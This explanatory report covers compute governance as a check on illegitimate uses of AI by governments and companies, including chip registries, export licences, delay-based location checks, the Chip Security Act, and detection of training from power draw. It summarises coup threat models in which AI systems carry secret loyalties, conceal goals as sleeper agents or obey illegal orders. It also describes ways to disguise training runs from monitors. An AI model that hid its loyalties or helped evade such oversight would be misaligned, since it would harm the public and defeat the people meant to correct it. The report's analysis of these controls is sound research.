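# Compute governance and legal limits on the illegitimate use of AI by governments and companies

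## What illegitimate use means and what compute controls and law can reach

Compute governance means using control over computer chips and data centres to see, steer or restrict what people do with artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and the chips that supply it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes governments that already practise compute governance, mostly for economic and military ends. In October 2022, for example, the United States barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most useful for AI. Some researchers now look to compute controls, alongside statutes, licences and contract terms, as a way to stop governments and companies from using AI to watch people, coerce them, or take and keep power without answering to anyone. Whether that can work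 depends largely on who the abuser is and what they already control.

### Lawful, unlawful and illegitimate

A use of AI is illegitimate if someone surveils or coerces people with it, or gains or keeps power through it, in a way that breaks the law or escapes the checks meant to hold that person to account. The definition includes escaping those checks because a lawful use can still be illegitimate.

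A government can use AI illegitimately without breaking any law. For example, a governing majority that expects to lose the next election might follow the proper procedure to pass a statute ending the courts' power to review the interior ministry's use of face recognition. The ministry might then record who attends opposition rallies. This use is illegitimate because the majority removed the check in order to stay in office. Leaders have also removed checks on their power through legal changes without AI. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes an "executive coup", in which a head of state packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and gradually changes the law until nothing constrains the office. His main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which observers widely considered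 authoritarian by 2020. He concedes that it is unclear exactly when the old order has fallen.

A shopkeeper who uses a face-recognition camera to spot shoplifters without getting the consent that local privacy law requires is surveilling people unlawfully, so he technically meets the definition of illegitimate use. But ordinary law can deal with him, because a data-protection authority can fine him, he will probably pay, and nobody gains or loses power. The difficult cases are those where a fine would not deter the offender or the offender could get it cancelled.

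Legitimacy is harder to write into a rule than legality. A court can decide whether a ministry had a warrant, but it is harder to judge whether a legislative majority changed a law out of conviction or to protect itself, because that depends on motive and the majority can claim conviction either way. At least one company still uses the term. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document called a constitution, and *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, quotes its instruction that Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks.

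### Who the abuser might be

The hard test for any safeguard is a small, determined group that intends an illegitimate use, plans for the safeguards, and will break or change rules to get past them. Such a group may be outsiders with no official role, the heads of an AI company, or a head of government with loyal officials, and each starts from a very different position.

| | Chips | Models | The regulator | The officers who enforce court orders |
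|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside group | What it can buy, rent or steal | Published models, which it can download and alter | No control | No control |
| Company leadership | Its own data centres, or large blocks of rented capacity | Its newest systems, including versions with few safety restrictions | No formal control, though it can lobby and often knows more than the regulator | No control |
| Government leadership | Public supercomputers, and whatever private capacity the law lets it requisition | What it buys under contract or demands on security grounds | Often appoints and dismisses its heads | Often commands them |

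An outside group can do more than its row in the table suggests. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who spent $200 and used a single chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model Meta had released for anyone to download. The altered model then answered the vast majority of harmful requests. But an outside group has no power over the people who would pursue it.

Government leaders are in nearly the opposite position. They may own few advanced chips and no leading model, but courts depend on the executive branch to carry out their judgments. In the United States, the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Department of Justice, whose head the president appoints, so the president's own subordinates would have to enforce a ruling against the president.

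### Training, inference and FLOP

To train a model, chips process enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions.

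Sastry and colleagues assume that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time, can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second, and they assume training achieves 30% of that speed. At that rate, the training run would take about 19 million chip-hours, or some 39 days on a cluster of 20,000 chips. At the rental price they use, $5.60 per chip per hour, it would cost roughly $105 million. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months over the thirteen years to 2023.

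Running one copy of a finished model takes much less compute than training it, perhaps a few dozen chips. Inference still uses most of the world's AI compute because companies run so many copies for so many users. Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90% of its workload. The risk of abuse is that someone could run a stolen or published model over a list of dissidents without the industrial plant needed to build a leading model.

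### Why chips are easier to govern than software

Sastry and colleagues base the case for compute governance on four properties of large-scale compute, the first of which is that it is detectable. A 20,000-chip cluster draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in a building that needs permits and a heavy grid connection. They cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. A determined builder could still hide the chips underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images of a data centre don't show whether its machines are training an AI model or storing bank records.

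Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. Two people cannot use the same processing time at once. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms for almost nothing once they are published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Nobody can measure a research team's skill that way, and a state that tried to ration researchers would conflict with their freedom of association and thought.

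The last property is a concentrated supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese firm TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and below. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main kind of AI chip. A rule that binds a handful of firms can therefore reach most of the world's advanced chips without affecting ordinary electronics. High-end AI chips were only about 1 in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022.

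All four properties depend on scale, so they weaken as a given task needs less compute. Every year, better algorithms achieve the same performance with fewer operations, and a dollar buys more operations. Specialised systems already need relatively little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models of any given year will still need the most compute, so a few visible developers will still build them. This is a good answer if the danger lies in having a better system than everyone else, but a poor one if it lies in reaching a fixed level of ability, such as recognising a face in a crowd, which takes less compute and money each year.

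### Seeing, allocating, enforcing

The same paper derives three uses of compute from these properties. A government can use compute to see who is developing powerful AI, such as by requiring cloud companies to identify large customers and developers to report training runs above a set number of FLOP. It can allocate compute by subsidising chips for universities or denying them to a rival state. It can also enforce rules through the hardware. One proposal is a chip that connects at high speed to only a limited number of others, so that its owner cannot assemble a large training cluster. Another is multiparty control, under which a system runs only if several key holders approve, much as nuclear weapons need authorisation codes.

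These ideas differ widely in readiness. Export controls and reporting rules already existed when the paper appeared, but the chip with limited connections did not. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues add in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work, that researchers had given many of the mechanisms only a cursory look. They also note that several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and say that suspicion about this is healthy.

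A more serious worry is that each of these uses is a form of power. Heim and colleagues warn that compute controls can infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. A register of who runs what on which chips would help a regulator find a rogue developer, but it would also help a ruling party find a newspaper that is using AI to sift leaked documents. Sastry and colleagues define the policymakers who would hold these tools as "(ideally legitimate) authorities", which allows that some may not be legitimate.

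### How a few people could use AI to take power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the old observation that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to carry out the orders and civil servants have to run the ministries, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. The paper identifies three ways advanced AI could remove that dependence.

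One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. The authors imagine an army that buys robots during an international crisis. The robots' software makes them follow both the law and the head of state but doesn't specify which comes first when the two conflict, so they might obey an illegal order. The army wouldn't have to consist entirely of machines. In the AXRP interview, Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe that all the other soldiers already support it. Davidson thinks it could be enough for a tenth of the force to act while the rest does nothing.

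Another is the secret loyalty, a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve one person or group. In one scenario, the head of an AI company replaces staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation then does the same to its successor, until the armed forces buy a descendant. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but the rest of the scenario was still conjecture in April 2025. Forethought itself judged that this kind of deception was basic and easy to discover, and that adding it to a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult.

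The remaining route is exclusive access. If only a handful of executives or officials can use systems that outperform every human expert at hacking, weapons design or political strategy, they gain an edge over all the institutions that would normally check them. Forethought expects rising training costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and expects leaders inside each of them to demand unrestricted use for themselves, citing security or productivity. Among other safeguards, it proposes sharing such capabilities among several independent parties. Access to the model may not be enough, though. Forethought notes that an advantage can persist when everyone has the same model but only a few have the inference compute to get the best out of it. Compute governance is therefore directly relevant to this route.

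All three routes assume AI much more advanced than the systems of April 2025. The AI would have to surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and some scenarios also require robots that can fully replace soldiers. The loyal workforce and secret loyalties routes also require armies or ministries to deploy such systems. The historical part of the case is solid (over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010), but the AI part rests on argument and invented scenarios, supported by a few laboratory demonstrations.

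Mass surveillance is the abuse that requires the least technical progress. Matching faces against a database, transcribing phone calls and flagging messages that insult a minister are clerical tasks, and police forces were using face recognition well before April 2025. Forethought observes that governments often hold legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. Cheap AI labour, even if mediocre, eases that shortage and lets a leader enforce the law selectively against opponents. Compute controls handle surveillance badly because much of it runs on small, specialised models. A state that wanted a large language model to read every citizen's messages would need a great deal of inference compute, which a chip register might reveal, but the state would probably keep that register itself.

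### Capability, conduct and the enforcer

Compute controls limit who can train or run a large AI system before anyone has done any harm. But the same cluster can train a model for cancer research or a model with a secret loyalty, and the number of chips doesn't show which. Law can distinguish between uses of the same technology. For example, it can forbid a ministry to track people at rallies while allowing it to search for a missing child with the same camera. But law depends on someone finding out what the ministry did and, usually, on a penalty that comes afterwards.

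Sastry and colleagues accept that policymakers often prefer to penalize harm after it occurs, and would reserve advance controls for harms too large for any offender to compensate. A successful seizure of power also warrants advance controls because the people who should be penalized would then control the courts.

Compute controls and laws also need an enforcer who is not the offender. This is easy to arrange when the offender is an outside group, but when it is a company's leadership, it depends on whether the regulator is independent of the company and understands its systems. As written, Anthropic's rule against helping to concentrate power applies to Anthropic too, but *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on the constitution, objects that the company writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it at any time. *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*,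 by the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its content decisions, similarly complains that the constitution says little about how anyone would hold Anthropic to account. A head of government who appoints the chip regulator and commands both the officers of the court and the army has the same control over enforcement.

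## Finding out who holds the chips

A government that wants to control large AI systems first has to know who has the chips. Nvidia knows which companies it sold to, but a buyer can resell the hardware, move it or rent it out without the sales record changing. Most practical experience with tracking chips comes from the American effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China, so the evidence concerns foreign smugglers and is less informative about officials or executives who misuse chips they lawfully own.

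### Sales records and a chip registry

A chip registry lists the owner and location of each advanced chip. Maintaining it is largely clerical work. The designer or server maker creates the entry, and every later seller has to report the resale. Since Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, a regulator could get most of the initial entries from one company.

The United States already collects some of this information. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, issued a rule on advanced chips. Suppliers that use the rule's exemption for American-owned recipients in five countries must report every month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its computing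 power, the quantity and the date. Malaysia's trade minister also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, could produce a fuller registry. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed a version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, that would allow but not require the Commerce Secretary to record the location and current user of every advanced AI chip sent abroad. The Secretary could demand these details from anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty.

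A registry's main weakness is that it relies on accurate reports from the people who fill it in. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual smuggling pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, and the registry would still list the chips in the third country.

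### Export licences

The November rule requires sellers to get an export licence before shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, which has its own exception for approved companies. BIS decides on applications case by case. For the first five countries, it considers the effect on American security, the quality of the country's export controls and how well the country works with BIS.

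Licensing delays honest buyers and takes up BIS staff time. A licence also relies on what the applicant says about the buyer, so, like a registry, it fails if the buyer is a front. The scope of licensing also depends on who governs. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in the November rule that created the new country list.

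### Inspections and sworn declarations

An inspector can go to the approved site and count the chips. This takes trained people, travel and the right to enter a building in another country, but checking only a sample reduces the cost. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 chips and 500 are missing. An inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random from the sales record and asks to see those chips has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing.

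That calculation assumes that the operator has no time to prepare and that the labels are genuine. Huizenga's text refers only to "periodic" audits or inventories. Rehman objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, because an operator who is warned can move the evidence. The text doesn't forbid surprise visits, so the Commerce Department could still require them.

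A sworn declaration is cheaper still, since a company only has to certify that it can account for its chips. Under Huizenga's text, only a company headquartered in the United States, a subsidiary of one, or another body that the Secretary considers reliable could make the declaration. An American company would also have to certify that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This may be adequate for a large cloud company that runs its own buildings. It gives little protection if the company's own managers are diverting chips, as American prosecutors alleged in March 2026 when they charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia chips to China.

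### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification means a technical or physical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. The method that has attracted most interest measures how long the chip takes to answer a message:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, such as a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the answer back. The signature proves which chip replied.
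3. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the answer.
4. The verifier multiplies half that time by the signal's top speed. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. In a 10-millisecond round trip, the signal travels at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. In general, the distance is at most *vt*/2, where *v* is the signal's speed and *t* the round-trip time. If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond round trip rules out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km away. A 30-millisecond round trip only shows that the chip is within 3,000 km, so it could be in Hong Kong. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in air, about 300 km per millisecond, in case part of the route is a radio link. The limit for a 10-millisecond round trip is then 1,500 km,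 which still excludes Hong Kong.

Indirect cables, busy routers and the chip's own processing time lengthen the delay and make the chip look farther away than it is. An operator can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. To make the chip look closer, the operator would need a false answer sent from somewhere nearer, so the method depends on keeping the key secret. Satellite positioning is a poor substitute because the signals don't penetrate data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

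The signed reply is a simple form of remote attestation, in which a chip issues a cryptographically signed statement about its identity or the software it is running. Here the statement covers only the chip's identity. The verifier learns roughly where the chip is but nothing about the data on it.

The cost estimates that Transformer collected are low. IAPS researchers thought the necessary software update might cost under $1 million. They also thought the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That might be too high, because a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers that Google already rents out. These figures come from people who favour the idea, and they cover the equipment but not the staff who would follow up on chips that don't respond.

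A chip that stops responding is the hardest result to interpret, because it may be in China, broken, in storage or on a network with no outside connection. A regulator has to decide how long an owner may leave a chip unresponsive and what happens after that.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, 2026), a week after the Supermicro indictment.

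Huizenga's June text would require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it. The requirement would cover only chips designed or marketed for AI data centres. Audits, declarations and landmark pings would all count as mechanisms, and the Secretary could require different ones for different regions and companies. The Secretary would have 270 days from enactment to propose rules and a year to finish them.

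Successive drafts of the bill have weakened its requirements. The August 2025 version (US House of Representatives, 2025) would have required every covered export to have a mechanism that permits location verification, whereas the 2026 text would accept a site audit instead. The March committee text, as Rehman quotes it, called for a final rule that "includes" a duty to report chips whose location the mechanism fails to confirm. By June, the text said the rule "may include" one. Without that duty, a company that ran the checks and got no response from a thousand chips would not have to tell anyone.

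The bill would locate chips but not disable them. Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip working outside a set area) or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Foster plans to introduce a separate bill on operating licences next year. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Rehman estimates that stronger mechanisms could take about four years to arrive, because the Secretary would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them.

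Industry groups have opposed the bill from early on. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and others asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae (2026), drawing on an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, though they never put anything in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his word alone proves little. However, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, concluded in September that signal-based checks were the cheapest of the bill's options, and Nvidia has since adopted a tracking requirement of its own.

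The objection about trust is stronger than the one about feasibility. Chinese authorities have already questioned Nvidia about hidden controls in its chips, and foreign customers who distrust an American tracking system could turn to a supplier such as Huawei. Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale when Transformer examined the argument in 2025. If it catches up, the registry would cover a shrinking share of the world's chips.

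The bill is close to becoming law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported in November that the Senate's annual defence bill already contained it and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 4 December 2026, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the final defence package, with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one will probably pass. If the bill becomes law this month with Huizenga's deadlines, exported chips would need a mechanism by December 2027.

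### Nvidia's own tracking system

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a tool for data-centre managers. Customers install a small program on their servers, and it sends data on temperature, power use, configuration and location to an Nvidia cloud service. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the tool was a weak defence against smuggling because customers could decline to use it, and that Nvidia could not use it to switch chips off.

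Nvidia has since made the tool harder to decline. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the company first required it from cloud companies in the region seeking official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced a wider requirement. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence to verify their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also promised to check sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, enough for five clusters of the size in the GPT-4 example.

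The announcement left out much of what the program needs to work as a control. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) found no start date and no precise method for establishing location, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no enforcement procedure or penalty. Fleet Intelligence also runs on servers that the customer controls, so a customer could try to alter the readings. A signed identity from the chip guards against this, but Fleet Intelligence checks signatures only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It supports the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, without that check.

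### Customers who rent

A location check won't reveal that someone in Shanghai is renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip really is in Malaysia. Finding this user requires a know-your-customer rule, which makes cloud providers identify the customers who rent their chips.

The BIS rule, in force since 19 November, creates such a duty indirectly. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea or certain other countries. To show that it did not know, the supplier must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their ownership. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre cannot or will not supply enough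 information, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a violation.

The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. A data centre that later starts renting to a restricted company needs permission, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Centres that were already doing so must get a licence within 90 days. The rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops and social networks, but it does not exempt centres that American companies run abroad.

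The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, or about 750 H100s. WilmerHale calls this low because the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. It is also low for training, since 750 H100s would need nearly three years to complete the GPT-4 run under the assumptions behind the GPT-4 estimate. But a company could stay under the limit and still do a lot of inference, such as running many copies of a model that reads intercepted messages.

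Suppliers and data centres bear most of the costs, since they must trace the ownership of their customers and sometimes of their customers' customers. False ownership papers would defeat the check, as they defeat a licence application. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS can legally impose every part of the rule, and a company facing a penalty could raise the same doubt in court. Nvidia says it supports legislation to settle the question.

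### Evidence from the smuggling cases

Smuggling estimates differ enormously, partly because investigators count different things. The Financial Times, cited by Transformer, found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. At about $40,000 per chip, that would be 25,000 chips, more than the cluster in the GPT-4 example. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified only $13.4 million of certain Nvidia chips on regional routes. That figure is best read as a minimum, since it leaves out shipments that investigators did not find. Nvidia, which has an interest in a low number, told MIT Technology Review that known diversion was insignificant and "a drop in the ocean" beside China's existing capacity.

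None of these figures measures the share of restricted chips that gets through. Grunewald says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre, so a few large undetected shipments could change any total. The evidence does show that organised buyers have evaded paper controls on a commercial scale.

Prosecutors have charged some of the people involved. Besides the Supermicro case, Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Charges may not lead to convictions, and they usually come long after the chips have arrived.

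Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia, is the largest open case. C4ADS linked it to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, and US authorities are conducting a criminal investigation into whether it smuggled chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it will cooperate. Huang has said that Nvidia studied all of Megaspeed's installations and "counted every one" of the chips. Even a perfect count would not show who was using the chips, because customers can rent them remotely. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department's inquiry passed to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials, but it did not establish that the contact caused the transfer. The episode still shows how closely the Commerce Department deals with a company whose sales it regulates.

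BIS also has few staff to do this work. In 2025, Transformer described the agency's resources as extremely constrained and a crackdown on smuggling as almost impossible. The November rule gives BIS more licence applications, monthly reports and existing data centres to review. Automatic location checks would save inspectors some trips, but someone would still have to investigate each chip that failed to respond.

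### Who escapes the record

These controls are aimed at foreign access to chips. Huizenga's text does not direct the Secretary to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States. Nvidia's tracking requirement covers foreign neoclouds, and the remote-access rule depends on where a customer or its parent has its headquarters. An outside group in Ohio that rented 700 chips through an American company would trigger none of them. The head of an American AI company who reserved a domestic data centre for private use wouldn't either, although Forethought describes exclusive access to inference compute as one route to power.

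A government's own leaders are even better placed to avoid disclosing their chips. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Secretary, whom the president appoints, would decide whether to create a registry, which companies' declarations to trust and when to waive the rules. Congress would receive reports on how well the chip security mechanisms work and notice of any waiver, but no list of the chips that federal agencies hold. If an interior security agency bought 5,000 chips for a data centre in Virginia, nobody would have to register them anywhere.

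Extending the registry to domestic chips would fix this for companies and outside groups, but not for the government, because the same executive could leave out its own purchases while looking up everyone else's. For a registry to reveal a government's chips, a body that the executive can't dismiss would need to receive sales records directly from Nvidia and the server makers, and have its own right to enter government data centres.

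## Finding out what the chips are used for

A regulator may know where 20,000 chips are without knowing whether they are training a model, answering customers' questions or sorting intercepted mail. To find out, it can ask the owner, look at the bills, measure the electricity, have the chips produce signed statements about their software, or demand records of the training itself. The more intrusive methods reveal more but are less ready for use.

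| Method | What a regulator learns | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting above a threshold | The developer's own figure for the size of a training run | Law in the EU; California uses a threshold too |
| Cloud billing and usage data | How many chips each customer uses, and for how long | Cloud companies already collect it |
| Workload classification | Whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else | Researchers have tested it on real chips, but on whole data centres only in simulation |
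| Remote attestation | What software a chip is running | Identity checks exist, but trustworthy monitoring firmware does not |
| Stored training records | The data, settings and steps of a run | Prototypes for small models; the full inspection scheme is a proposal |

### Self-reporting above a threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above the same threshold to the federal government from October 2023 until President Trump revoked the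 order in January 2025. GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would exceed the European threshold but not the American ones.

We can estimate the hardware needed for 10²⁶ FLOP by assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. This is about 40% of an H100's top speed, slightly higher than the 30% in the GPT-4 estimate.

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so finishing the run in that time requires about 32,000 chips. A run at the European threshold requires about 3,200.

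Self-reporting takes little effort, and an honest company will comply, but no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking the figures companies report (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Even accurate figures would not reveal whether a model has a secret loyalty.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, an eighth of the Californian threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act, without a full vote of Parliament, but experts disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would adjust the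 threshold whenever a model reached a given score on capability tests with less compute than before, which would lower it over time. Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to watch the few leading developers as their training runs grow. A regulator that wants to keep track of a particular ability has to lower it, and would eventually be collecting reports from universities and small firms.

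A developer can also get a more capable system without a larger training run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, including fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on a narrower task) and spending more compute at inference. SB 53 covers some of this by counting a developer's later fine-tuning toward the compute total. Inference is harder to cover. A model that samples many answers and reasons longer about each one might match the performance of a model with a hundred times its training compute. Neither the European threshold nor the revoked American one counted inference compute.

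### Billing and usage data

Cloud companies already record what each customer rents, for how long, how the chips are connected and how much data passes between them. They need this information for billing and fraud detection, so a reporting duty would add little work. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost nearly $390 million at the rental price in the GPT-4 estimate. A cloud company could warn the regulator when a customer reached a tenth of that total, without looking at the customer's data or code.

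A customer could avoid the warning by splitting the work among a dozen providers. Someone would then have to add up their records, and each provider would have to know which chip-hours went into training. Billing data also doesn't cover companies or governments that run their own data centres, so it is most useful against an outside group that rents its chips and least useful against the leaders of a large AI company or a security agency.

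### Telling training from inference by power draw

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a chip is doing from measurements such as power use and network traffic. It is possible because training involves steps that inference doesn't. In both, the model processes some text and makes a prediction (the forward pass). In training, the chips then calculate how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass) and adjust the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as reading it.

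Training and inference also differ in how their power draw varies over time. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the power draw rises and falls about once a second. The load from inference depends on when users send requests, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains that it varies at random.

Classifiers that detect AI training are very accurate when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They then spent five rounds disguising training runs and improving the classifier in response. The hardest disguises were designed using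 knowledge of the classifier's inner workings, and it caught 43% to 87% of these runs when the disguise was new to it. It caught at least 99.6% of training runs spread over several chips, even when they were disguised, which is encouraging because large runs need many chips.

False alarms would still be a burden. The classifier labelled about 3% of other work as training, so in a data centre with 10,000 chips doing permitted work, it might flag 300 at any moment. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could hide training by sending the regulator old readings from permitted work.

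A sensor that belongs to the inspector avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four disguises. Their improved detector caught three of them at least 99% of the time and the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, though an added rule raised that rate to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. An earlier assessment, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), had suggested that a 20% slowdown might be enough to fool many such methods. The new results are better for the inspector, but a government with a large budget could try far more than four disguises.

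Another approach is to record what permitted work looks like and treat everything else as suspicious. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 running a small model. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, it can later miss hidden training if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording "permitted" work.

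A meter on a building's power supply would be easier to install than a probe on each of 32,000 chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). With five minutes of data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, checking every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day at each site. With a full day of data, the method detected at least 87% of runs that used the strongest disguise, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. In small training experiments, that disguise multiplied the compute needed by roughly two to four. These results still need confirmation in a real data centre, and other equipment with a regular cycle could also trigger the alarm.

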